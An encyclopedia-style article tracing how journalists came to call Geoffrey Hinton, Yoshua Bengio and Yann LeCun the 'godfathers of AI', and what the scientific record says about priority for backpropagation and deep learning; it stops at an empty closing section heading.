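# The "Godfather of AI" Label for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun

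## Who the three are and how the label arose, up to 2019

"Godfather of AI" is a nickname that journalists use for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and, in the plural, for Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun together. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, a yearly prize from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) that reporters often call the Nobel Prize of computing. They won it for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all of the AI that now makes the news. In the oldest dated example of the nickname found so far, from 2013, Hinton is the godfather of neural networks, not of AI as a whole. A newspaper first called him the godfather of AI about four years later.

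### The three men

Hinton, a Londoner born in 1947, studied experimental psychology, did odd jobs and carpentry, and started a PhD on neural networks at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. He later worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then left for the University of Toronto in 1987. According to *Mr. Robot*, Onstad's (2018) profile in the magazine Toronto Life, he left partly because the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. Google hired him part-time in 2013, and he stayed until April 2023. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His entry in The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Geoffrey Hinton*, mentions the nickname before the Nobel.

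Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. As a master's student in the late 1980s, he "fell in love" with the idea that one could work out how the brain works and build AI at the same time, he told WIRED for *The Godfathers of the AI Boom Win Computing's Highest Honor*. When he won the Turing Award, he was 55, was scientific director of the research institute Mila, and had co-founded the company Element AI.

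LeCun comes from a suburb of Paris. He did postdoctoral research under Hinton. GeekWire reported in 2019 that he then worked at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, where Bengio was a colleague. At the time of the award he was chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. He and Bengio also co-directed Learning in Machines and Brains, according to Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*. Hinton had started this program of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

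### Neural networks against symbolic AI

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. A unit adds up the signals it receives from other units, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and passes a signal on. The programmer gives the network examples, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", rather than rules for what to look for. After a wrong answer, a learning procedure slightly adjusts the strengths in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. The strengths store what the network has learned. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before.

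Symbolic AI, the older approach, uses programs that apply explicit rules to stored facts, so somebody has to supply the rules. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton said the symbolic school takes reasoning to be the core of intelligence. He thinks the brain stores no symbolic expressions and works with "great big patterns of activity". A language model similarly turns the word "cat" into a long list of numbers that captures a lot of information about the word.

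In his favorite illustration, people must decide that all cats are one sex and all dogs the other. He says men find it obvious that the cats are female and the dogs male, though to his surprise some women don't. People reach this answer through many loose associations about cats, dogs, men and women rather than through logic, and lists of numbers can represent such associations.

For much of Hinton's career, neural networks were out of favor. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled that his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had given up on them at about the time Hinton arrived, and kept trying to talk him out of them. Hinton repeatedly asked for another six months, promising to switch to symbolic AI if he had nothing working by then. The other students told him that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved the approach was nonsense. In 1969, Minsky and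 Papert had shown only that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot compute certain things. Their result did not cover deeper networks, but nobody had a good way to train those.

Neural nets later fell out of favor again. LeCun told The Verge in 2019 that researchers could not publish work on them between the mid-1990s and the early-to-mid 2000s. "It was a bit taboo," he said. The three men got money from the Canadian government and spent it on meetings, workshops and summer schools, which kept a small community going. In 2009 two of Hinton's students built a network that did slightly better on part of the speech recognition problem than systems refined over decades. In 2012 Hinton and his students entered ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, and beat the next-best program by more than 40 percent. After that, large numbers of researchers switched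 to neural nets.

Hinton had not wanted neural networks to be called AI. In the 1970s, and to some extent in the 1980s, he said in the Edinburgh interview, "AI meant symbolic AI", and "neural nets and AI were opposing approaches". Once the networks started to work, people began to call them AI. Hinton tried to get them to stop but found it hopeless, because politicians, funders and companies wanted to use the word. It still irritates him, partly because governments now give out large sums for AI, by which they mean neural networks, and symbolic researchers ask for a share.

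"Godfather of AI" is a rather odd title for Hinton, because when he was a student, "AI" meant an approach he rejected. The title fits only the meaning most people have given the term since neural networks succeeded. Hinton was still arguing against the older approach just before the Turing Award. Other researchers, including Gary Marcus of New York University, argued that deep learning would need help from symbolic methods to reach human-level intelligence. In the interview for Bloomberg's *Three 'Godfathers of Deep Learning' Selected for Turing Award*, Hinton mocked this idea, comparing it to having electric motors, which are more efficient, and using them only to inject fuel into a gasoline engine.

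### Father and godfather

Calling someone the father of a field means claiming that it began with him, and so that he published the idea first. A godfather need not have created anything. In church, he sponsors someone else's child at baptism and promises to help bring the child up. In the movies, he heads a crime family, and his power comes from the people who owe him something. Reporters probably don't weigh this distinction when they write a headline, and many readers will take "godfather" as a more colorful "father", but the label's accuracy depends a good deal on which meaning one has in mind.

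"Godfather" in the sense of a sponsor fits Hinton well. Frank Rosenblatt, a scientist at Cornell, had proposed a neural network machine in the late 1950s, before Hinton worked in the field. Alongside his own technical work, Hinton spent decades keeping the idea alive and training people in it.

"Godfather" in the sense of the head of a clan fits Hinton too. Onstad wrote that dozens of his former students had become prominent in universities and at Facebook, Google, Apple and Uber. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came out of the same lab. The University of Toronto put together a sort of family tree, *Six degrees of separation*, which includes Brendan Frey, who finished a PhD under Hinton in 1997 and later founded Deep Genomics. Hinton told Onstad that very few people had believed in the approach, so the students who did came to him. He could then pick the ones with good judgment, which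 he said "means they agreed with me."

The label fits Bengio and LeCun less well. LeCun was Hinton's postdoc and appears in the Toronto family tree, so he is arguably as much a godchild as a godfather. The case for calling all three godfathers rests more on what they did together, with the Canadian funding and the summer schools, when few others would support neural networks.

Onstad introduced Bengio as a member of what tech circles called "the Canadian Mafia", a rival nickname that left less doubt about which meaning people had in mind. LeCun was not a Canadian citizen and did not live in Canada, but the money and many of the connections were Canadian.

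### From neural networks to AI, 2013 to 2018

In May 2013 a reporter for Wired described Hinton as "widely known as the godfather of neural networks". A Wikipedia discussion page wrongly credits the phrase to Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher. The words in the article are the reporter's own.

Ng did use a version of the label elsewhere, in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, a video for his online courses at DeepLearning.AI. He told Hinton that "a lot of people have been calling you the godfather of deep learning", so he was repeating other people's usage. The Wired reporter was also repeating existing usage, since "widely known" only makes sense if people were already using the name before May 2013. They presumably used it inside the field, where it would have left few dated traces. It is unclear who said it first.

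The next dated example comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind team, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. The Canadian magazine Maclean's interviewed Hinton about the win in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, which uses two technical variants of the label interchangeably. The subheading calls him "the godfather of 'deep learning'", and the body says he is "considered the 'godfather of neural networks'".

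Readers could also tell from the label why a magazine would ask Hinton, in Toronto, about AlphaGo, a program he had not built. He had stayed up until two in the morning to watch its games, like many other people, and he credited the DeepMind team, whose speed had surprised him.

His answers were calming, unlike what reporters would later attach to the name. Asked whether it was preposterous to fear deep learning, he compared AI to a backhoe, which saves a lot of digging but can also knock your head off. His proposed remedy was a political system that would keep people from using the technology for bad purposes. He declined to predict anything more than five years out.

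On 26 August 2017 The Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, called Hinton the "Godfather of AI". Among the dated examples this is the first in which the object is the whole field. Toronto Life followed in February 2018 with the same wide object, artificial intelligence. (Onstad's profile, on the magazine's website from 29 January, has a more careful subheading: "Canada's most influential thinker in the field of artificial intelligence".)

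In four years, then, Hinton had gone from godfather of a technique to godfather of a discipline. This kind of inflation usually starts with the scientist, but Hinton had been arguing against equating his field with all of AI. A likelier cause is that by 2017 most of the AI that newspapers wrote about was deep learning, so the two terms had come to refer to the same products. "AI" is also short and needs no explaining in a headline.

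Narrower forms of the label stayed in use alongside the wider one. In April 2018, almost a year before the Turing Award, *Canada's AI explosion* (McBride, Mouallem and Semeniuk, 2018) referred to three people "credited with being the founding fathers of deep learning", two of whom worked in Canada. The phrase was already plural, but it used "fathers" instead of "godfathers" and referred to a technique rather than to AI as a whole.

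### March 2019: three godfathers

ACM announced the award on 27 March 2019. The German research center DFKI reposted the release, *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2019). The headline credits the three men only with fathering a revolution, the takeover of the field by a method. The release also describes their efforts to "rekindle" interest in neural networks, which implies that others had been interested earlier. The official citation, which ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* reproduces, uses no family terms. It honors "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks an essential part of computing. Bengio's own institute, Mila, kept ACM's phrase and quoted "fathers of the deep-learning revolution" in *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*.

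The press mostly preferred "godfathers", but reporters disagreed about what the three were godfathers of. Bloomberg's story described them as "often referred to collectively as the 'Godfathers of Deep Learning'", and "often" suggests that the plural was in use before the prize. The same text also ran on the website of Bloomberg's Canadian channel, as Bloomberg News' *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019). An editor had changed "deep learning" to "artificial intelligence" in the headline, which also wrongly implied that LeCun was Canadian.

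The Verge used the broader label in its headline, *'Godfathers of AI' honored with Turing Award, the Nobel Prize of computing* (2019), which survives in a repost at ict.az. The article says the three are "sometimes called the 'godfathers of AI'" and won the prize for developing "the AI subfield of deep learning", so the label refers to the whole field although the award was for work in one subfield. That sentence puts the label in quotation marks and qualifies it with "sometimes", but near the end the article uses it as an ordinary description, without either.

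The technology site BGR used the same form on the day of the announcement, in *The 'godfathers of AI' just won this year's Turing Award* (2019). WIRED's "Godfathers of the AI Boom" is perhaps the most defensible headline, since one can date the boom to 2012 and trace it to a method these men had championed.

Some newspapers used "pioneers" instead of "godfathers" in their headlines. The New York Times ran *Three Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence Win Turing Award*, and The Christian Science Monitor ran *Artificial intelligence pioneers awarded tech's 'Nobel Prize'*. "Pioneer" is a weaker claim, because it means only that someone was among the first in a field.

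By the following week the label was a stock phrase. On 2 April Jonathan Vanian wrote in a Fortune newsletter that the three were "otherwise known as the 'godfathers of deep learning'". A day later McLellan (2019) credited "Godfathers of Deep Learning" to The New York Times in *Geoff Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio Win 2019 Turing Award*, a blog post for the chip-design software company Cadence, though the Times headline contained no such phrase. McLellan added that the newspaper presumably meant it "in the non-mafia sense".

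None of the three used the attention to warn of catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio told Bloomberg that they worried about misuse, above all weapons that find and engage targets without human input, but both expected the benefits of deep learning to outweigh the harm. LeCun thought that human-level intelligence was a long way off. He told The Verge that there were "probably another 50 mountains to climb", including some not yet in sight, and that researchers had climbed only the first, or perhaps the second.

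## How the label spread from 2023 and what the three say about it

Four years after the Turing Award, most newspaper readers still did not know who Hinton was. Mayalo (2024), in *Profile*, a portrait for the South African newspaper Business Report, called him a big name in AI "but largely unknown outside it". In the spring of 2023 he suddenly appeared on television around the world. "Godfather of AI" had been in print for more than five years by then, so reporters already had a label for introducing him to people who didn't know him.

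### March to May 2023

On 25 March 2023 CBS broadcast an interview with Hinton by the reporter Brook Silva-Braga. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and people wanted to know where such programs came from. The network's page for the video, CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" talks impact and potential of new AI*, explains the label by saying that Hinton had "championed machine learning decades before it became mainstream", which is the sponsor's sense of "godfather". The page calls him "a" godfather, but the written story, CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023), calls him "the" godfather.

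Silva-Braga asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed, put the chances somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and then said it was "not inconceivable". Articles that quoted the last two words often left out the rest of the exchange.

*The Godfather Of A.I. Opens Up*, Hummel's short report for the business site Leaders, was fairly cheerful rather than a warning. It led with Hinton's view that the technology was the next industrial revolution, and with his pride that ideas others had thought "nonsense" were working out. Hummel wrote that Hinton was dividing his time between Google and the University of Toronto, so the label was already in headlines while he worked at Google.

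On 1 May 2023 The New York Times published a report by Cade Metz headlined "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". In 2019 the newspaper's headline about the Turing Award had used the word "pioneers". Hinton told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

Other outlets picked up the story and the label within hours. Fortune (2023) described Hinton that day as "often referred to as 'the Godfather of A.I.'". The technology site Neowin used the label in a headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023). CBS returned to its March interview and its own longer wording in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google to talk about the tech's potential dangers*. Later that month, King's College, Cambridge, where Hinton had become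 a student in 1967, invited people to a wine reception and *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI* (2023).

Hinton objected to the Times report's account of why he left Google, not to the nickname. Neowin reported that he wrote on Twitter on the day of publication that Metz had implied he left to criticize Google. Hinton said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which had "acted very responsibly".

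At the end of May, Fortune applied the label to all three again in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, an article about Bengio (Pringle, 2023). Its newsletter had called them "godfathers of deep learning" in 2019, and now they were godfathers of AI. Pringle traced the nickname to the Turing Award, but Hinton had it about two years earlier. The article also opens by declaring that the three "aren't thrilled" with how the technology is evolving. That is an odd description of LeCun, who Hinton later said was sure that people will always stay in control of it. A collective name makes it easy for a writer to attribute one attitude to the whole group.

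### Why the label suited the story

Hinton's name meant little to most readers when the 1 May headline was written. A computer scientist leaving Google is hardly news, and "Turing Award winner" needs explaining. Readers can gather from the three words "Godfather of A.I." that he was involved early, presumably wanted the technology to succeed, and is therefore warning about his own work. That makes a much better story, though whether it should make anyone believe him more is a separate question.

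Hinton's identity was also most of what made his warning news. Metz himself wrote that Hinton was joining "a growing chorus of critics", and Hinton had not signed the open letters that other critics had published that spring. Others had already said much of what he said about danger. Unlike them, he had spent half a century working on the technology and had just given up his job.

"Pioneer" would have been accurate too, and Metz used it in the first sentence of the report. But "godfather" also implies a promise to look after a child, which "pioneer" does not. The line under the headline uses this sense, describing Hinton as having "nurtured" the technology and now worrying that it would cause serious harm. The Mafia association probably helped too, by adding a little menace to a story about danger.

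Hinton's own account is more mixed than the story of the maker who repents, though. He had told Metz that only part of him felt regret. In October 2023 he said on the CBS program *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets, because of the technology's enormous potential, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*. A photographer who visited him at home for the portrait series *New Heroes* (2026) also came away with "no sense that he regretted the work".

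### From nickname to credential

The University of Toronto used a broader version of the label in 2023 than it had in 2017. When The Daily Telegraph called Hinton the "Godfather of AI" in a 2017 profile, the university retold the profile but narrowed the title to "'godfather' of deep learning", apparently because someone there thought the larger claim was too broad or at least not the usual one. By October 2023, the university was describing Hinton as "often dubbed" the godfather of artificial intelligence. It also named a video *The Godfather in Conversation*, apparently assuming that viewers would know which godfather it meant.

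A year later, *In his words*, the university's report on his Nobel Prize press conference, described him as "widely regarded as 'the godfather of AI'". The change of verb from "dub" to "regard" turned a nickname into a judgment about his place in the field. Nothing new had been discovered about the history of neural networks in the meantime. The label had simply become familiar, and the university had obvious reasons to like it.

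Magazines found another use for it. In November 2023 The New Yorker ran a profile titled "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built". Its writer explained the choice of subject to Scanlan, in an interview for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard. AI was a complicated topic with at least a century of history behind it, and one could not fit all that into a single piece, but writing about Hinton "would get you into the ballpark". This is a sensible way to write a profile. It also means that one man stands in for a great many others, and the title makes the substitution sound natural. ("Built" goes further than "godfather" does, too.)

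In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton University for work on artificial neural networks. He said in the Nobel Prize's own interview that he hoped the award would lead people to take what he says about AI more seriously. Editors kept using the nickname, mostly alongside "Nobel laureate". The headline on Mayalo's portrait, published the day after the announcement, calls him the "soft-spoken godfather of AI".

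Hinton could be introduced without the label. When Callaway (2026) interviewed him for Scientific American about the state of American science, the title was just his name. The line below it called him a "machine-learning guru", and the introduction gave his field, his university and his Nobel Prize. That was enough to introduce him, which suggests that by 2026 the label was used more out of habit than necessity.

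### The label in 2026

Even so, the press kept using the label. On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a briefing on AI for US senators, led by Senator Bernie Sanders. A week later the Arkansas public radio station KUAR carried an interview with him from the national program Here & Now, under the headline *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). The caption on its Getty Images photo calls him "an emeritus professor dubbed the 'godfather of AI'", and the file photo from the news agency AFP that ran with Mayalo's portrait has a similar caption. Captions are probably one way the label spreads, because an editor who needs a photo of Hinton gets the nickname with it and has no particular reason to remove it. By October the label was also appearing in political coverage, in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (2026).

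It also survives translation, at least into Greek. The Greek word νονός (nonós) means a sponsor at baptism and is also the Greek title of the Mafia film, so journalists can carry the label over with both of its senses. They have not agreed on the rest of the phrase:

- Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report for HuffPost Greece on the Capitol briefing, has "νονός του AI", with the English abbreviation and a masculine or neuter article.
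- Arseniou (2026), in *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, on the news site iefimerida, makes the abbreviation feminine and puts only the word "godfather" in quotation marks.
- Tsailari (2026), in *Ο νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί*, again for HuffPost Greece, spells out "artificial intelligence" in Greek and drops the quotation marks.

Arseniou and Tsailari both published on 4 November, and both headlines follow the label with the verb προειδοποιεί, "warns". The godfather who warns had become a stock figure, and Greek newsrooms adopted that figure along with the label.

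In English, the title no longer refers to just one man. In April 2026 the World Economic Forum published Pomeroy and Whiting's *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (2026). The article presents Hinton and LeCun as Bengio's mentors, although LeCun was his colleague at Bell Labs. In May the trade publication Capacity ran *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026), whose headline describes "AI godfather LeCun" taking aim at "AI's doom machine". Someone who skims headlines could easily mistake the two men for one person who feared AI in April and dismissed such fears in May.

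These examples show only how far the label has reached. The amount of writing about AI grew enormously between 2019 and 2026, so the examples can't show whether writers used the label more often per article about AI by the end of that period.

### What the three say

Hinton's first known comment on the name came in 2017, in the Daily Telegraph profile that the University of Toronto retold: "I feel slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather." He did not object to the "AI" part in that sentence, although he disliked hearing people call neural networks AI.

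Eight years later, Hinton seemed either less embarrassed by the label or resigned to it. In June 2025 Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, told him that "they call you the godfather of AI". "Yes, they do," Hinton said, according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2025). When Bartlett asked why, Hinton said that he had pushed neural networks for about 50 years, and that so few people believed in them that the students who did came to him. He had already made the point about students to Toronto Life in 2018.

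When Bartlett asked why he had thought that modeling AI on the brain would work better, Hinton said that John von Neumann and Alan Turing, two founders of computer science, had believed in the approach early on, and that it would have won acceptance much sooner if either had lived longer. He did not claim to have invented anything, which makes this a modest account of the title and a more accurate one than most newspapers give. Bartlett then asked whether he had known how dangerous AI could be "when you became the godfather of AI". Hinton replied that he had been slow to understand some of the risks, and did not object to the phrase.

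The photographer behind *New Heroes* thought in 2026 that Hinton seemed "slightly amused by the title". This impression fits Hinton's gradual shift from embarrassment to indifference.

Bengio and LeCun have each been called a godfather of AI in at least one interview without objecting. On the podcast Radio Davos in January 2026, Robin Pomeroy introduced Bengio as one of "a handful of people" often referred to as a godfather of AI, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Bengio began with his concerns about AI systems and never mentioned the name. Hosts often record such introductions afterwards, so he may not have heard it. *The Power List* (2024) in Maclean's, which ranked him first in AI, described him as surprisingly self-effacing for someone with such a nickname.

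When LeCun was still chief AI scientist at Meta, the host of Big Technology Podcast welcomed him as "a man known as the godfather of AI". LeCun replied, "Pleasure to be here." His reply is weak evidence that he accepted the label, since few guests begin by correcting a compliment.

### Fathers and a godmother

Some writers called Bengio a "father" rather than a "godfather" of AI even before the Turing Award. In November 2018 his institute posted *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI is worried about its future* (2018), about his wish to stop talk of an AI arms race. The 2023 description of a founder of AI who worries about the technology had therefore appeared more than four years earlier, though about a different person and a different worry. In June 2019 an interviewer visited Bengio in Montreal and used the singular. The resulting blog post, *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of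 AI*, calls him "well-known as the 'father of AI'" for his contribution to deep learning.

Journalists also call Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, the "godmother of AI". Li led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used in the contest that Hinton's students won in 2012. The title suits her much as "godfather" suits Hinton, since she supplied something that neural networks needed to develop.

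Some press reports call the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber the "father of modern AI". That title is a claim about who came first, and Schmidhuber argues that the three Turing Award winners were not first.

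## What the scientific record says about who built deep learning

Schmidhuber's complaint concerns deep learning. For AI as a whole, the dates alone show that the three did not come first.

### The founding of AI

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, who had coined the term for the proposal, organized the workshop with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester. Hinton was eight at the time, and LeCun and Bengio had not been born.

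Neural networks are older still. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) starts their history in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a model neuron that adds up weighted signals and outputs a 0 or a 1. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are repeatedly active together. Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 network had three layers of units and learned to interpret images, though he could adjust only the weights between the last two layers. So Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were not the first to work on either symbolic or neural AI.

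"Godfather of AI" fits only the newer meaning of "AI", and an argument for treating that newer AI as a separate field comes from Schmidhuber, who disputes the credit given to the three men. In his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he wrote that neural networks are closer to cybernetics, the older study of feedback and control in machines and animals, than to what people traditionally called AI. If so, the Dartmouth workshop founded a different field, and "Godfather of AI" is justified only to the extent that "godfather of deep learning" is.

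### What ACM credited to each man

ACM gave its technical reasons in the release that DFKI reposted. The main ones are:

- Hinton showed in 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, that backpropagation lets a network find its own internal representations of data. He invented the Boltzmann machine, an early network with this ability, with Terrence Sejnowski in 1983. In 2012 he improved image networks with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever.
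- LeCun developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small feature at every position in an image. He also proposed an early version of backpropagation and found ways to speed it up.
- Bengio combined neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences, which went into a system for reading handwritten checks. In 2000 he introduced a way to represent the meanings of words as long lists of numbers. His group later worked on attention, by which a network selects the parts of its input to use, and (with Ian Goodfellow) on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete and one of them learns to make realistic images.

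ACM's account is mostly careful. For example, it credits Hinton with a demonstration of backpropagation, not its invention. ACM is much less careful in the background paragraph, where it dates the use of neural networks for recognizing patterns to the 1980s. Rosenblatt had built such a network in hardware more than twenty years earlier.

### How backpropagation works

When a network gives a wrong answer, it has to change its weights, and backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error. A network with one input and two weights is enough to show the method:

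y = w2 · w1 · x

With x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, the output y is 6. Suppose that the right answer is 5, and define the error as ½(y − 5)², which here comes to ½. The calculation runs from the output back to the input:

1. As y grows, the error grows at the rate y − 5, which is 1.
2. The weight w2 multiplies a signal of w1 · x = 2, so a small increase in w2 raises y by twice as much. The gradient for w2, meaning the rate at which the error grows with it, is 1 · 2 = 2.
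3. A change in w1 reaches the output through w2, which triples it. The gradient for w1 is therefore 1 · 3 · x = 3.

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should come down, w1 by more. Subtracting a twentieth of each gradient gives w1 = 1.85 and w2 = 2.9, and the output drops from 6 to about 5.37. Training repeats this step many times, with many examples.

The mathematics is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. The bookkeeping took much longer to work out. The calculation for w1 reuses the 1 obtained at the output, and in a large network this kind of reuse yields the gradients for all the weights in a single backward pass. Without it, one has to change a weight slightly, run the network again, measure the change in the error, and repeat the process for every other weight. Minsky once experimented with a machine that learned in roughly this way, one weight per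 cycle, but it never learned much, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, an essay that draws heavily on interviews with the researchers.

### Who invented it

In the early 1960s, Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus used forerunners of backpropagation in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal. Their methods passed gradients back from each stage of a process to the one before. As Schmidhuber points out, these methods did not handle connections that skip a stage or reduce computation when most possible connections were missing.

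Seppo Linnainmaa solved the general problem in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which included computer code. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long computations. According to Schmidhuber's mailing-list post *Who invented backpropagation?*, the thesis does not mention neural networks. It was also in Finnish, and Liu found that hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

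Paul Werbos developed backpropagation with neural networks in mind. As a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, he arrived at it by trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. By his own account, his committee first doubted that it would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard PhD. He got the degree in 1974 by using it to fit a model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation.

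Writers disagree about how much of modern backpropagation is in Werbos's thesis. Liu treats the thesis as the starting point for the version used in neural networks. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), Schmidhuber wrote that the thesis lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form, and he dated the first application to neural networks to a 1982 paper by Werbos.

Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked out backpropagation again in 1982 without knowing about the earlier work. When he told Hinton about it, Hinton said it wouldn't work. Hinton thought that units which started out alike would stay alike, and that the network would get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. He worked on Boltzmann machines instead, and returned to backpropagation only after trying for more than a year to make them perform. None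 of his students would write the program, so he wrote it himself in a weekend.

Hinton's 1986 work with Rumelhart and Williams added evidence that the method was worth using. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged that they "reinvented" a scheme others had already applied to related problems. More importantly, they showed that a network with a hidden layer, one between input and output, could learn tasks that are impossible without such a layer. The standard example is "one or the other but not both", which Rosenblatt's network could not learn. They also explained what the hidden units were doing. The academy had just given Hinton a Nobel Prize and had good reason to present his work as original, so its choice of "reinvented" is fairly strong evidence that the method was not new.

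Hinton does not dispute any of this. When he won the Honda Prize in 2019, Schmidhuber objected that its organizers had credited him with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reproduces Hinton's answer on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that it could learn interesting internal representations, and said this had made it popular. He called press reports that he had invented it "completely wrong". After the Nobel announcement, he said that Rumelhart should have won the prize, according to the University of Toronto's *'One of the great minds of the 21st century'*.

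Liu credits Linnainmaa with priority but not "paternity", since almost nobody in neural networks learned the method from him. Liu gives Rumelhart paternity without priority, and Werbos both. This is one essayist's opinion and rests partly on people's memories decades later, but the distinction seems right. Even if "father" is read generously, as whoever the later work descends from, Rumelhart deserves at least as much credit as Hinton.

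### Other work that came earlier

Backpropagation is the clearest case, but there are several more.

In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, published a learning method for networks with many layers. They added layers one at a time, fitted each to the data by regression, and then removed the units that did not help on held-out examples. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described an eight-layer network. Schmidhuber calls him "the father of deep learning" and says he overcame the limits of single-layer networks four years before Minsky and Papert published their book about those limits.

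Schmidhuber also thinks that Hinton should have cited Ivakhnenko's work in 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues trained deep networks layer by layer. Ivakhnenko had trained networks this way, but he fitted each new layer directly to the right answers. Hinton's layers learned from data without labels, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network.

In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari of Japan proposed training multilayer networks by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the weights a little after each example or small batch. He and his student Saito used this method to get a network to learn internal representations, nearly two decades before the 1986 paper. In the interview that Liu quotes, Rumelhart said Amari had probably made the discovery too, "but he didn't do anything with it". That is a little harsh, because Amari's computers were a tiny fraction as powerful as Rumelhart's. In 1972 Amari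 also published a network that could recall stored patterns, ten years before John Hopfield published a similar one that earned him half of the Nobel Prize.

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, from 1979, already had the basic layout of a convolutional network, with layers that detect features across the whole image alternating with layers that shrink the result. Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation. Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation in 1987 for speech, and LeCun's team did so for images of handwritten digits from 1989. By the mid-1990s, several American banks were using LeCun's networks to read checks. ACM is therefore accurate in saying that LeCun "developed" convolutional networks, though it would have been wrong to say he "invented" them.

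In their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that Rumelhart and colleagues had first demonstrated the idea behind Bengio's word representations on toy data, and that Bengio's group then demonstrated it on real sentences.

Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997. LSTM is a network for sequences such as speech, with memory cells that can hold information over many steps. Schmidhuber says that in 2007 LSTM networks beat traditional speech recognizers on certain tasks, two years before Hinton's students got their speech result.

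### The image contests of 2011 and 2012

In 2010, Dan Ciresan, a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group, trained a deep network with plain backpropagation on graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The network set a record for recognizing handwritten digits. Until then, many researchers had believed that deep networks first needed a separate round of training on unlabeled data, as in Hinton's 2006 work.

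In 2011 Ciresan's convolutional version, DanNet, won a traffic sign recognition contest. By Schmidhuber's account, it did twice as well as people and three times as well as the next-best program, which LeCun co-authored. DanNet won four image contests before the ImageNet deadline in September 2012.

The ImageNet winner was AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. *Deep Learning for AI* gives two main reasons for its victory, the more than a million labeled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected and Krizhevsky's very efficient use of several GPUs. Apart from a few novelties, it describes AlexNet as "basically just a feedforward convolutional neural net" of the kind LeCun had been building for years. The paper does not specify what Sutskever or Hinton individually contributed. ACM listed the result under Hinton's name and mentioned both students.

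Schmidhuber is right that DanNet came first and that the two systems were similar, but that does not mean AlexNet mattered less. ImageNet required recognizing a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs, a much broader test than traffic signs. Most computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed features after AlexNet's result in 2012, even if they should have noticed the approach a year earlier.

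### Schmidhuber's case and the replies

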